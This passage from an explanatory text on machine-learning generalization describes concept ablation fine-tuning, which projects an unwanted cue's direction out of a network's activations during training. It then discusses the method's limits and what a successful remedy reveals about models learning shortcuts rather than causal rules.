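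Concept ablation fine-tuning works on the network's activations instead of its prompts. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). The experimenter looks for a direction in the activations that represents the unwanted concept and removes it throughout fine-tuning. For activations h and a direction v of length 1, the network uses

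h′ = h − (h · v)v

in place of h. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, removing the cue's direction would leave only the causal factor to learn from. In tasks where a cue predicted every training answer, the method improved accuracy on tests that reversed the cue.

Removing a cue's direction from the network's representations during training requires no examples that contradict the cue, but somebody has to find that direction and recognise what it represents. Removing it may also weaken the representation of the causal factor. If the directions for the cue and the causal factor have a cosine similarity of 0.8, removing the cue's direction leaves only √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 of the causal factor's length. And if the network also represents the cue in a second direction, the model can still learn to rely on that one.

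### What a successful remedy shows

When one of these changes improves performance on a reversed cue, the model must have been able to learn a better rule, so its size or architecture alone can't explain the original failure. But the model may not have known that rule before the change. Lin and colleagues' models already followed new commands early in training, so varied prompts could preserve an existing ability. By contrast, Lu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model made far fewer errors in its formulas after RLVR, which suggests that it got better at the calculation itself.

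The new rule may also be another shortcut, like the one BERT learned for passive sentences after training on HANS-style examples. A model trained on causal questions with random letters as variable names can't rely on the names, but it could still use the question's wording or the number of variables. Experimenters need to test it on cues that the change in training didn't target.
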